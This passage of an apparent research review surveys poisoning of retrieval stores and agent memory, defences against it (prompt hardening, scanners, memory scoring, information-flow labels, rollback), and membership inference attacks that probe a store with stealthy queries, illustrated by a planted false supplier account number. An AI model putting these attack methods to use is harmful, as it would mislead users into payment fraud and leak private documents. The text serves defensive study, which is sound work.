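| An instruction to be cautious about evidence | 70 | 55 |

The keyword method looks slightly better than TrustRAG when measured by string matching, but TrustRAG does much better when only endorsements are counted. Telling the model to be cautious increased endorsements on Natural Questions and raised them from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA. Operators should therefore test a warning before adding it to the system prompt.

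The judge's definite verdicts on endorsement matched those of human readers on 64 of 69 replies, but it gave no definite verdict on many others. On 200 unpoisoned HotpotQA questions, it could not determine whether the answer was correct in 147 cases with TrustRAG, compared with 80 without a defence. TrustRAG may avoid false answers partly by being vague, and Dahal and Xiong don't establish how useful its answers are.

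The number of planted texts can also decide whether a defence works. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that make the system refuse to answer when the retriever's scores form an unusual pattern, with a threshold set for 1% false alarms. On HotpotQA, the two best detectors stopped 59 of 60 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded with one planted text, but none of 96 with five. A single planted text probably stands out because it scores far above the genuine passages, whereas five planted texts all have similar scores. Clustering has the opposite weakness, since it needs several similar texts to detect an attack. An operator could use both methods, but would get false alarms from each.

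### Planted text that needs a true document

Dahal and Xiong tested PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with five planted texts per question. The attack succeeded 92 times, and in 91 of those cases at least one of the texts produced the false answer without the other four.

The researchers also built a test called the split-knowledge probe, in which the planted text should work only when combined with a true document. For example, an attacker could plant a note saying that Halden Metals now collects Norrby Steel's payments. The genuine supplier list contains Halden's account number. If a user asks where to pay Norrby, the assistant might combine the two documents and give Halden's account number, although the planted note doesn't contain it.

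To check whether the false answer requires both documents, Dahal and Xiong ran each case with both, only the true one, only the planted one, and neither. They call a case strict if the false answer appears only when both are present. Of 311 candidates on Llama 3 8B, 27 produced the false answer, and seven of those were strict. In 17 of the 27, the planted document alone was enough to produce it. With a different retriever there were two strict cases, and with the larger Llama 3.1 70B there were none.

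The attack rarely works yet, but a filter that judges each text by itself would have trouble catching it, because the planted text doesn't have to state the false answer. Answering from each passage separately should stop the attack, but it also makes it harder to answer legitimate questions that need two documents.

### Finding the responsible text afterwards

Traceback methods start from a wrong answer and look for the text that caused it. RAGOrigin assigns responsibility to individual texts in the corpus, and TRACE measures how much particular tokens influenced the answer. A simpler test is to remove suspect passages and ask the question again. In Dahal and Xiong's experiment with five planted texts on Natural Questions, the attack made 90 answers false, and removing all the planted texts eliminated 87 of those false answers.

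An investigator who removes one passage at a time would often miss the cause, because any remaining planted text could produce the same answer. The investigator should therefore also test each passage alone.

Traceback can begin only after someone notices a wrong answer. At the pump company, that might not happen until Norrby complains that it hasn't been paid. Traceback could still prevent the next wrong payment, and if the wiki records who wrote each page, the company could also find other pages changed from the same account.

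### More true documents and fewer writers

Adding correct text is a simple defence that needs no detector. For RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues made larger versions of their corpora with extra passages that supported the correct answers. On Natural Questions, a medium-sized addition cut the ASR of PoisonedRAG's black-box version from 62% to 11%. CorruptRAG's planted corrections again held up better, with the second version falling from 88% to 50%. (A language model judged these answers, so the figures aren't comparable with Zou and colleagues'.)

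In a private corpus, the operator can also control who can write to it. The pump company could let only two people in accounts edit the page with suppliers' bank details, and require a second person to approve each change. If the assistant answers payment questions only from that page, it won't use a false account number from a supplier's website, however well the attacker has optimised the web page for retrieval. A dishonest clerk or someone with a stolen password could still put a false number on the company's page. Provenance records would then show which user account made the change and what else it had edited.

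Provenance is harder to use as an automatic measure of trust. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, a text's source perfectly distinguished planted texts from genuine ones, but only because the researchers had assigned the sources themselves. They warn that this result doesn't show how well trust scores would detect real attacks.

On the open web, the operator can't choose who publishes. A record of origin can show which site a page came from, but not whether the page is true, and an attacker can register new sites cheaply. Voting among passages treats each passage as independent, so five of the Pravda network's sites in the results would count as five votes. An operator could give the whole network a single vote, but would first have to find out that the sites belong together.

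## How well can an agent's memory be protected from planted text?

The pump company can decide who edits the page with its suppliers' bank details, but its assistant writes its own memory, based partly on emails from strangers. Defenders can try to stop the assistant from saving planted text, limit what a saved note can make it do, or remove the note afterwards.

### Telling the model what not to save

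The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions on the six models they had attacked, with each model writing its own memories through a tool. Simple hardening is a rule against forming memories from instructions hidden in outside content. Optimised hardening starts from the same idea, but a program called GEPA repeatedly rewrites the wording to stop attacks that get past it. Strict marking puts tags around outside content and forbids saving anything from inside them. The fourth version combines marking with simple hardening.

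The researchers also built an adaptive attack by repeating their search for a hostile template, this time with access to the defended prompt. The table gives the write rate for behaviour goals in percent, first for the original attack and then for the adaptive one.

| Model | No defence | Simple hardening | Optimised hardening | Strict marking | Marking and simple hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
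| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8, 93.2 | 0.0, 2.6 | 69.6, 84.0 | 16.0, 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6, 90.4 | 1.2, 15.2 | 4.6, 4.8 | 1.8, 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0, 6.6 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6, 98.8 | 6.2, 64.6 | 4.8, 3.2 | 3.4, 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4, 96.6 | 0.4, 25.2 | 78.8, 67.4 | 68.2, 56.4 |

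(For DeepSeek under optimised hardening, the paper's text gives 21.8% where its table has 25.2%.)

Optimised hardening cut Kimi's write rate to 6.2% under the original attack, but the adaptive attack brought it back up to 64.6%. Claude and Gemini stayed at zero. The same pattern appeared with action goals, where the adaptive attack raised Kimi's rate from 2.5% to 37.5%.

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the original, for example on DeepSeek with marking. A real attacker could use either, so the higher figure in each pair is the better guide. By that measure, an operator who chose the best of the four defences for each model would keep the write rate below 4% on five models and at about 25% on DeepSeek. However, the operator would need to have seen these results to choose that way, and an attacker could also keep adapting.

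Pulipaka and colleagues checked that both kinds of hardening still let users save memories by asking directly. This check doesn't cover assistants that should also learn from documents. For example, if an email from Norrby Steel says the company wants invoices as PDFs, an assistant that obeys the strict marking will not remember that preference.

### Scanners and confirmation

A scanner is a separate model that reads each document before the assistant does and tries to remove the hostile passage. The best one in the same study, Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the passage. The researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers that detect attacks from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. With as few as 125 training documents, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.95. They require access to the model's internals, and a probe trained on one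 model did no better than chance on another until the researchers aligned the two models' activations. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a reliable threshold, as the tests of corpus filters showed.

The attack in that study contains a request to save something, which a detector can look for. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection defences on MPBench, where many attacks contain no such request. They call an attack strong-signal if its text has detectable signs, such as a command or a claim repeated many times, and weak-signal if it looks like an ordinary fact, past task or procedure. The table shows the share of attacks each defence detected and the share of harmless texts it flagged.

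| Defence | All attacks | Strong-signal | Weak-signal | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 68% | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53% |

Retraining or adapting three of the defences for memory poisoning had mixed results, and every version missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose from 18% to 47%, but its detection of strong-signal attacks fell slightly. After retraining, CommandSans detected 61% of all attacks and flagged only 9% of harmless texts, a bigger improvement than the paper's discussion suggests. PromptArmor's performance got worse.

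Torres and colleagues found a similar gap with their GhostWriter emails. PromptArmor, running on an OpenAI model, caught 85% of the emails that gave blunt instructions but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request. DataFilter caught no emails of either kind. Dash and colleagues conclude that defenders should check what the agent is about to store, because a false bank detail looks like any other text when it arrives.

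One such check is to ask the user before saving. The confirmation has to be separate from the conversation, because Rehberger's attack on Gemini worked by turning a "yes" to another question into permission to save. A button beside the exact text of the proposed memory would prevent this. A false memory would still be saved if an employee, shown a note with Norrby's supposed new account number, pressed the button without ringing Norrby to check.

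### Scoring each memory

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues built, has a language model judge each candidate memory before the agent stores it. There are three write policies. The first, S1, asks only whether the memory will be useful. The second, S2, gives each memory scores from 0 to 1 for usefulness u, reliability r, type t and origin o. Software then calculates

$$U=0.6u+0.4r \qquad\text{and}\qquad V=t\,(1-o)$$

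and stores the memory only if U is above 0.4 and V, its vulnerability score, is below 0.6. An instruction has t = 1 and a plain fact has t = 0. The user has an origin score of 1, and an untrusted email has 0.2.

An instruction from a stranger gets V = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so S2 rejects it. But if the stranger's email states a new account number for Norrby, it gets V = 0, because facts get V = 0 whoever sends them. Even if the judge considers the number completely unreliable (r = 0), U is 0.6 as long as the judge also considers it essential (u = 1), so S2 stores it. This weakness probably explains part of the policy's poor results. With GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it let in about 70% or more of the texts that stated false facts or made polite requests.

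S3 is much stricter. It scores each memory on seven items, including its source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. A memory that could do harm fails regardless of its other scores. A second judge then looks for signs that hostile text has manipulated the first. With S3, the average write rate fell to 15% on three of the four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the checklist poorly, the rate was 77%.

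AM-Sentry can also screen memories at retrieval. Another judge removes memories that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or come from an untrusted source and contain instructions or unverifiable claims. With both S3 and this screen, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour on the three stronger models, and 20% did on Llama.

The defence made the agents only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues tested them on a simulated work week that included genuine changes, such as moved deadlines. For A-MEM, the stricter settings typically lowered the score for matching a reference answer by 0.01 to 0.04, and the agent called the right tools about as often as before. Llama lost more because it rejected many legitimate memories. The researchers acknowledge that the weights in their formulas are guesses, and they tested only attackers who didn't know about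 the defence. The 12% should count as a best case, given what happened to optimised hardening on Kimi.

### Separate memories and expiry dates

Some protection comes from how the operator organises the store. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, keeps each memory private by default and shares it only on explicit instruction. This would stop attacks that need a shared memory, such as MINJA, but not an attack emailed to the victim.

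Current defences typically check an entry only when the agent writes it, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026). That paper calls for expiry dates, version histories and rollback, as in databases. Because later notes can repeat a planted one, as in MemoryDojo, they would have to inherit its expiry date for the planted text to expire.

*MemGuard* (2026) reassesses memories after they are stored. It keeps a verifier's scores and usage statistics with each memory, and uses these to rank doubtful memories lower or retire them. It improved agents' performance on four benchmarks, but it was designed for that purpose and not to resist attackers, so a planted procedure that completes the user's task and also copies a file to a stranger might score well.

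### Comparing memories with one another

A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence by Wei and colleagues, looks for memories that conflict with the others. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the agent reasons separately from each retrieved memory, and the system measures how far each line of reasoning diverges from the rest and treats outliers as suspicious. It also stores past failures as lessons, which the agent consults before it acts.

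A-MemGuard has the same weakness as voting among retrieved passages. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that it works against an attack that plants few records but fails against FARMA, the paper's own attack, which adds consistent forgeries to the store until they are the majority. The method also needs more than one record to compare, so *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version, skips the check when the agent retrieves only one. Torres and colleagues add that the method doesn't suit memories made of facts, such as an account number, because they contain no reasoning to compare.

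*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops over 95% of attacks and reduces speed by about 15%. However, the survey attributes A-MemGuard to different researchers and describes the check as happening before the agent writes, so this second-hand figure is weak evidence.

### What information-flow control guarantees within a session

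The defences described so far all depend on recognising planted text. Information-flow control instead tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. The best-known version for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025.

In designs of this kind, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text can influence it. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted content, such as an email, and extracts what the plan needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and attaches labels to every value. *SPA* (2026), a later design, gives the rule for combining them. If a step s uses the values x₁ to xₙ, its integrity (how far the system trusts it) is the lowest among those values and the context c in which the step runs:

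$$I(s)=\min\{I(c),I(x_1),\dots,I(x_n)\}$$

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay Norrby's latest invoice, and the plan is to find the invoice, extract the account number and make the payment. If the invoice came by email, the extracted number has low integrity, even if it looks harmless. The payment tool requires high integrity, so the software refuses the payment or asks the employee. A hidden instruction in the invoice also can't add a step to the plan.

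The guarantee covers actions, and it holds only if the labels and rules are correct. It also normally ends with the session. In *MemLineage* (2026), Ouyang and Hou point out that Fides, a similar system, does not keep its labels when a model turns what it has read into a new memory. If the assistant notes Norrby's "new account number" today, it can retrieve the note next month and treat it as its own knowledge.

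### Labels that survive rewriting

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this loss of origin "laundering". In their example, a web page tells the agent to resume a certain workflow, and the summarising model stores this as the user's own workflow. In one test, 99% of the memories made from hostile content gained authority this way, but only 8% led directly to a harmful action. A store can therefore contain many mislabelled notes even when few attacks succeed.

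Their defence, PPMF, keeps the label outside the text. Software sets it according to the channel through which the information arrived, and the summarising model can't change it. A claim q in a memory can have no more authority than the least trusted of the sources that support it:

$$\mathrm{auth}(q)\le \min_{o_i\in\mathrm{supp}(q)}\mathrm{auth}(o_i)$$

Here supp(q) is the set of sources behind the claim. The label can rise only when the user confirms that particular use through the interface, so writing "the user confirmed this" in an email does not raise it.

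PPMF then compares the label with the risk of the action. Outside information is enough for reading, opening pages requires support from the user's own history, and payments, messages and password changes require a recorded confirmation. To find which memories support a payment, the software follows explicit links or matches details such as the account number. If several memories match, it uses the least trusted one.

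Xu and colleagues tried this in a web sandbox with 20 attacks and five legitimate tasks. Without a defence, all 20 attacks succeeded. A content filter let six attacks through and blocked all five legitimate tasks. PPMF blocked all the attacks and allowed all the legitimate tasks, largely because every legitimate task came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did. The test shows that the software applies its rule correctly. It did not measure how often real users would have to confirm something, or how soon they would start confirming without reading. PPMF also depends on correct labels. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations in a larger test, 9% of attacks succeeded.

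The hard part is deciding which sources influenced a rewritten note. MemLineage estimates the strength of each link between an old memory and a new one, and passes on the untrusted label only across links above a threshold. Ouyang and Hou show how this can fail over several rewrites. If the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker, the fifth has

$$0.9\times0.7^4\approx0.22$$

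A threshold of 0.3 would detect the planted text after the first rewrite but miss it by the fifth. A lower threshold would still detect it then, but would also label more harmless notes as untrusted.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes TMA-NM, a design in which anything derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool given untrusted data. The design does not estimate strengths. The agent can use an untrusted value in a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources support the value or the user gives a single-use approval for that exact action. Several copies of the same false claim don't count as support.

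Louck tested five approaches on eight models from 2025 or earlier. Laundering here means having the agent summarise the planted text, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or planting several copies.

| Approach | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing links between memories | 0% | 47% |
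| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Louck designed both the winning defence and the test, and wrote imitations of the competing approaches. The within-session version performs the same as no defence because it treats everything in memory as clean. Its row therefore shows the effect of not tracking planted text between sessions, and is not a result for CaMeL itself. The labels also held when Mem0 rewrote the memories, which is more persuasive evidence. The attack success rate in that test fell from 50% to zero, and the agent still carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

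A strict rule can leave an assistant with little it may act on. In another of Louck's tests, removing the two ways to raise trust cut the agent's usefulness from 96% to 77%. To limit this loss, *AgentKernel* labels each memory separately, so that one bad email doesn't taint a whole session. But a summary that mixes a contract with a stranger's email still needs a label, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* treats finding a rule that still works after text is rewritten, without severely limiting the agent, as an open research problem.

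None of these limits stops a false answer. If the employee asks for Norrby's account number and makes the payment herself, the assistant takes no action that the software could block. Louck's design can only show her where the number came from.

### Removing a planted memory

Suppose the company discovers in April that an email planted a false account number in the agent's memory in March. Deleting the note made from that email may still leave the number in summaries and later notes.

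*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes such a chain. An agent's memory held a wrong name for a button on a web page. The error was repeated in a second memory as a general statement about the site, and shortened in a third to a ready answer. Methods that only deleted the three memories removed the error but didn't recover the right answer. The paper's method follows the links between memories, deletes all three, writes corrected replacements and reruns the affected steps.

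Removal can also destroy good memories. In *MemSecBench* (2026), which tested 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, the repair removed the planted memory in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases. It preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, therefore scores recovery as

$$RC=\frac{2\,ER\cdot UR}{ER+UR}\times RR$$

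where ER is the share of planted entries removed, UR the usefulness retained and RR the resistance to the planted text coming back. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does wiping the store.

In a test with 30 planted entries, provenance records helped recovery most. Content detectors from OWASP, a security non-profit, scored only 0.036 because they check for injected commands and leaked secrets, not plausible falsehoods. No automatic method could remove a hostile instruction embedded in a legitimate memory without harming the rest of the store. If one note contains both Norrby's real delivery date and a planted instruction, deleting the note also deletes the date. The paper's tool sets such notes aside for a person to review.

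Restoring the whole store to its state before the March email would be simpler, but the assistant would lose every genuine memory added since then. A selective rollback needs old versions of each entry, links from each entry to its sources, and a list of copies in summaries, search indexes and other agents' memories. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) stresses that a selective rollback repairs only the material derived from the planted text that someone has found, so the system should record what it checked and what lies outside its control.

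Few systems have these features. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on persistent agents and found a rollback mechanism in 27. Rollback also can't reverse payments. The pump company would need a log of which memories each payment relied on, so that it could find the payments made to the false account and ask its bank to recall them.

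## Can an outsider tell whether a document is in the store?

An attacker can carry out membership inference just by asking questions, without planting text as in the attacks described so far. For example, the pump company's competitor could question the customer version of the assistant to find out whether a leaked draft of a recall notice is real.

Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024), in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, define the task as deciding whether a document d is in the retrieval database D from the system's final output alone. If the attacker asks n questions and gets the answers r₁ to rₙ, the attack is a function

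$$\mathcal{A}(d,r_1,\dots,r_n)\in\{0,1\}$$

where 1 is a guess that d ∈ D and 0 a guess that it is not. The attacker already has d, or something close to it, which usually makes this easier than extraction.

### Why a yes or a no matters

Simply knowing that a particular document is in the store can reveal private information. *Generating Is Believing* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical database, where finding someone's record could reveal the history of their illness. However, an attacker may well have only a name and a few guessed details, whereas most studies assume a complete copy of the record.

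That assumption suits copyright disputes better, because publishers have their own articles. Some developers keep copyrighted text out of a model's training and put it in a retrieval database instead (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2024, *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). A publisher could use membership inference to look for its work there, and Anderson and colleagues suggest using the result as evidence in court. Xu and colleagues list two methods, S-RAG and SMA, that adapt the technique for privacy audits and for tracing an answer to its source.

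Researchers first developed membership inference for training data. A model's weights change only slightly with each training document, so those attacks look for small signs, such as unusual confidence in a text. They seldom work on large language models. A retrieval system can put a document's own words in the prompt, which affects the answer much more, but only if the retriever finds the document. The attacker's question therefore has to get the document retrieved and draw out an answer that would be different without it.

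Li and colleagues tried four training-data attacks on RAG systems and got AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.58. AUROC measures how well an attack's scores rank stored documents above absent ones, and 0.5 is chance.

### Asking the system directly

Anderson and colleagues paste the document into a question that asks whether the text appears in the system's context. As in PoisonedRAG, the copied text makes the question and the document similar, which helps retrieval. The retriever found more than 95% of the stored documents.

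The tests used 10,000 questions from patients to doctors and 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with 80% of each set in the store. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of stored documents that the attack detects, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of absent documents that it wrongly reports as stored.

| Model | Medical, TPR | Medical, FPR | Emails, TPR | Emails, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
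| Flan-UL2 | 100% | 61% | 100% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 20% | 78% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 10% | 61% | 17% |

(These are the best results from five wordings of the question, so an attacker who had to choose one in advance might do worse.)

Flan-UL2 answered "yes" for more than half of the documents that were not in the store. One likely reason is that the question includes the document's text, which puts it in the prompt even when the store doesn't contain it. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to any attack that sends the whole text.

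*DCMI* (2025) corrects for models that answer yes too easily. The attacker asks about the document and then about a slightly altered copy, counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and subtracts the second result from the first, so a yes to both gives a score of 0.

Anderson and colleagues also tried telling the models to refuse questions about what was in their context. On the medical questions, this cut Llama's TPR from 95% to 9%. Flan's TPR fell from 100% to 67%, but its FPR fell from 61% to 2%. The attack on Flan therefore missed more documents, but a yes became much stronger evidence that a document was in the store.

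### How much is a positive result worth?

How likely a positive result is to be correct also depends on how many of the candidate documents are in the store. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 1%, and someone uses it on 10,000 documents. If 1 in 100 of them is in the store, the attack detects 40 of the 100 stored documents and wrongly reports 99 of the 9,900 absent ones as stored, so 40 of its 139 positive results are correct, or 29%. If half of the documents are in the store, the attack gives 2,000 correct positives and 50 false ones, so 98% are correct.

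In general, if π is the share of candidates in the store, t the TPR and f the FPR, then

$$P(d\in D\mid\text{positive})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Given Llama's results on the medical questions, a positive result would be correct 83% of the time if half the candidate documents were in the store, but only 5% of the time if 1 in 100 were. Researchers usually test on equal numbers of stored and absent documents. This is close to the situation of a competitor who has a leaked notice and good reason to think it genuine. Someone who tries thousands of documents to find a few that are stored needs a much lower false positive rate.

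A negative result from the invented attack is weak evidence that a document is absent, so a publisher shouldn't treat it as an all-clear. The attack misses 60% of stored documents. Even if the document was as likely to be in the store as not before the test, a negative result still leaves a 38% chance that it is there.

### Getting the system to complete the document

Li and colleagues' attack, S²MIA, sends only the first part of the document. If the store contains the document, the answer should resemble the rest of it. The attack measures this resemblance with BLEU, a score based on shared words and phrases. It also uses the answer's perplexity, which should be low if the original was in the model's prompt.

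On two sets of trivia and search questions, S²MIA had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.89 with five models. Much of this performance came from perplexity, which requires the probabilities the model gave each token, and many systems don't reveal these. In one test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 without them. According to the paper's abstract, the attack escapes three defences, but the results contradict this for two of them. Rewording the question, or telling the model to summarise and not repeat, cut the AUROC to between 0.49 and 0.61.

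The choice of documents is also a problem, because each one was a question with its answer and the attack sent the question. A model that knows the answer can produce a similar answer whether or not the pair is in the store.

MBA, the attack by Liu and colleagues, divides the document into equal parts, uses a small language model to find the least predictable word in each, and replaces that word with a numbered blank. It avoids common words like "the" and allows for misspellings, which the system might correct when it fills in the blank. The altered document is still similar enough to the original for the retriever to find the original. If the system fills in enough blanks correctly, the attacker concludes that the document is in the store.

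In the draft recall notice, the blanks might replace a batch number and the name of a faulty seal. A model could guess "pump" from the surrounding text, but not the batch number.

On medical conversations, a system running on GPT-4o mini filled in about 90% of the blanks for stored documents and 20% for absent ones. The AUROC for distinguishing stored from absent documents was 0.86 to 0.90 on three datasets, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 when the researchers blanked out random words.

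Liu and colleagues also report a precision (the share of positive results that are right) of 90% to 97%. They describe a test set with equal numbers of stored and absent documents, but most of their precision and accuracy figures are consistent only if about 80% of the documents were in the store. In that case, a method that always answered yes would have a precision of 80%, and MBA's 91% precision on web passages from MS-MARCO would mean an FPR of about one in three.

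### Questions that only the document answers

A question full of numbered blanks doesn't look like something a customer would ask. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Interrogation Attack, in which the attacker asks ordinary questions instead.

GPT-4o reads the document and writes a short description of its subject and 30 yes-or-no questions about its details. Each query combines the description, which helps the retriever find the document, with one of the questions. For the recall notice, the description might mention a seal fault in a certain pump, and one question might be whether the fault affects units made before March. A second model, GPT-4o mini, answers the same questions from the document, which gives the attacker an answer key.

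If rᵢ is the system's answer to question i and gᵢ the answer in the key, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[r_i=g_i]-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r_i=\text{don't know}]\Big)$$

Each correct answer adds a point, and each "I don't know" subtracts λ points. A wrong answer doesn't change the score, because Naseh and colleagues consider "I don't know" a stronger sign than a wrong answer that the document is absent. If λ is 0.5, a system that gets 27 of 30 questions right and answers "I don't know" to one scores (27 − 0.5)/30 = 0.88. One that gets 12 right and answers "I don't know" to 15 scores (12 − 7.5)/30 = 0.15. The attacker sets the threshold using documents known to be absent.

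Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on three public collections of scientific and medical papers, with four models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each collection, they used 1,000 stored and 1,000 absent documents. The systems reworded each query before searching, as many real ones do. The researchers also measured how often two detectors flagged each attack's queries. One was GPT-4o, instructed to look for attempts to probe the context, and the other was LakeraGuard, a commercial product. The last column gives the TPR with the threshold set for a 1% FPR, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and collection.

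| Attack | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by LakeraGuard | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 100% | 16% | No threshold to set |
| S²MIA | 63% | 7% | 14% |
| MBA | 93% | 97% | 37% |
| Interrogation Attack | 1.2% | 5% | 62% |

According to the paper's abstract, the Interrogation Attack has twice the TPR of earlier attacks at a 1% FPR, and detectors flag earlier methods up to 76 times more often. On average, its TPR is closer to 1.7 times MBA's, and that advantage depends on the system rewording the queries. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and no rewording, MBA's TPR was 75% to 99%, compared with 33% to 78% for the Interrogation Attack. Even with rewording, MBA did better on two of the three collections with that model. The stronger argument for the Interrogation Attack is that its queries get past a filter.

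However, the detectors judged each query separately. Thirty questions in a row that begin with the same description would look much odder together than any one does alone.

The attack costs $0.017 per document at January 2025 prices, which covers writing the description and questions and producing the answer key, but not any charge for using the target system. The AUROC ranged from 0.93 to 0.995, but a high AUROC did not always mean a high detection rate at few false positives. With Command R on COVID-19 papers, the AUROC was 0.96, but the true positive rate was only 30% at a 1% false positive rate.

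### Getting more from each question

A yes-or-no question reveals little, since a system with no relevant information can still get half the answers right by guessing. Later attacks are designed to extract more information, such as *E-MIA* (2026), which turns specific details of the document into an exam with four kinds of question and grades the answers.

*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes MEntA, an attack that uses five open questions per document. The attacker splits each answer into separate claims and uses a small model to check whether the document entails each one, meaning that the claim must be true if the document is. If the document is a recall notice, an answer that the recall covers ceramic seals sold since March gives the attacker two claims to check. Entailment is a stricter test than similarity, because an answer about a different recall could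 use much the same words without following from this notice.

MEntA reached an AUROC of 0.991 with five questions per document, compared with 0.915 for the Interrogation Attack. It needs no answer key, and Nguyen and colleagues report a total cost up to 65 times lower. A GPT-4 detector caught only about 6% of its queries. Nguyen and colleagues describe the queries as free of templates, but their example begins with an instruction to answer from the context or say "I don't know". Customers seldom write that, so a filter could look for it.

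*BudgetLeak* (2025) compares the system's behaviour under different limits on answer length, rather than relying on the answer's content alone. The paper calls this a black-box attack, but Nguyen and colleagues class it as gray-box, meaning it needs some access beyond ordinary questions and answers. Someone using a customer chat window usually can't set the maximum length.

### Testing an agent's memory

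An agent's memory is harder to test because each entry may be only a sentence long. Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, also point out that the agent may work out the answer from related memories, or the model may know it from training.

Under their exact rule, a statement is a member only if the memory contains it word for word, while a looser rule also accepts an entry with the same meaning. Their main experiments use the exact rule, so the attacker starts with the precise wording of the entry.

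In this attack, the attacker asks several questions, each leaving out a different detail. If the entry is "Norrby Steel wants invoices as PDFs", the attacker might ask in one question which format Norrby wants and in another which supplier wants PDFs. The attacker also asks how the agent knows. An agent with only related memories may get some of the questions right but struggle to answer them all or give a convincing source. Another model scores each reply against the original statement, and the attacker averages the scores.

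Chen and colleagues tested this on Mem0 and MemGPT, another memory system, with three sets of conversations. At a 1% FPR, the TPR was 45% to 91%. The Interrogation Attack had a TPR of 43% and 50% on one set and zero on the other two, although its AUROC was never below 0.88. The zeros probably occurred because more than 1% of the absent statements got the highest possible score, so no threshold would be strict enough to exclude them.

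The agents ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current assistants. It is also unclear who would carry out this attack. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can talk to the agent but can't read other users' memories. If each user has a private memory, only its owner can test it. The danger is greater when an agent's users share a memory, or when the agent replies to strangers on its owner's behalf.

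### What spoils the inference

Stored documents that resemble the candidate can cause false positives. In one of Naseh and colleagues' examples, the candidate paper was absent, but the retriever returned the same similar paper for all 30 questions about it, and the system answered from that paper. In one collection, absent documents above a certain level of similarity scored higher the more closely they resembled something in the store.

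Before their tests, Naseh and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the absent documents from the collections. This was necessary to make the labels correct, but it made the task easier than it would be at the pump company, where the wiki might contain four drafts of the same notice. Whether near-duplicates matter depends on what the attacker wants to know. A competitor who tests for the fourth draft and detects the third still learns about the recall. Near-duplicates are a bigger problem for a publisher, because several newspapers may report the same facts, and a system that answers every question about the publisher's article correctly could be using a rival's version.

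The model's own knowledge also causes false positives. For one paper that was not in the store, Llama 3.1 answered 23 of the 30 questions correctly without any documents. Naseh and colleagues suspect that its training data included one of the three collections or similar text. Nguyen and colleagues used the same public collections for MEntA, so their results may have the same problem.

Private documents largely avoid this problem, but contracts and invoices often follow a standard form, and questions about the standard parts would not reveal whether a particular document is in the store. Naseh and colleagues also warn that their attack needs documents long and specific enough for 30 distinct questions.

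Stronger models could make the results better or worse. The Interrogation Attack missed some documents because the model couldn't answer a question even with the right document in the prompt, and a stronger model would make fewer such mistakes. But it would also answer more questions correctly without the document, which would increase false positives on public subjects.

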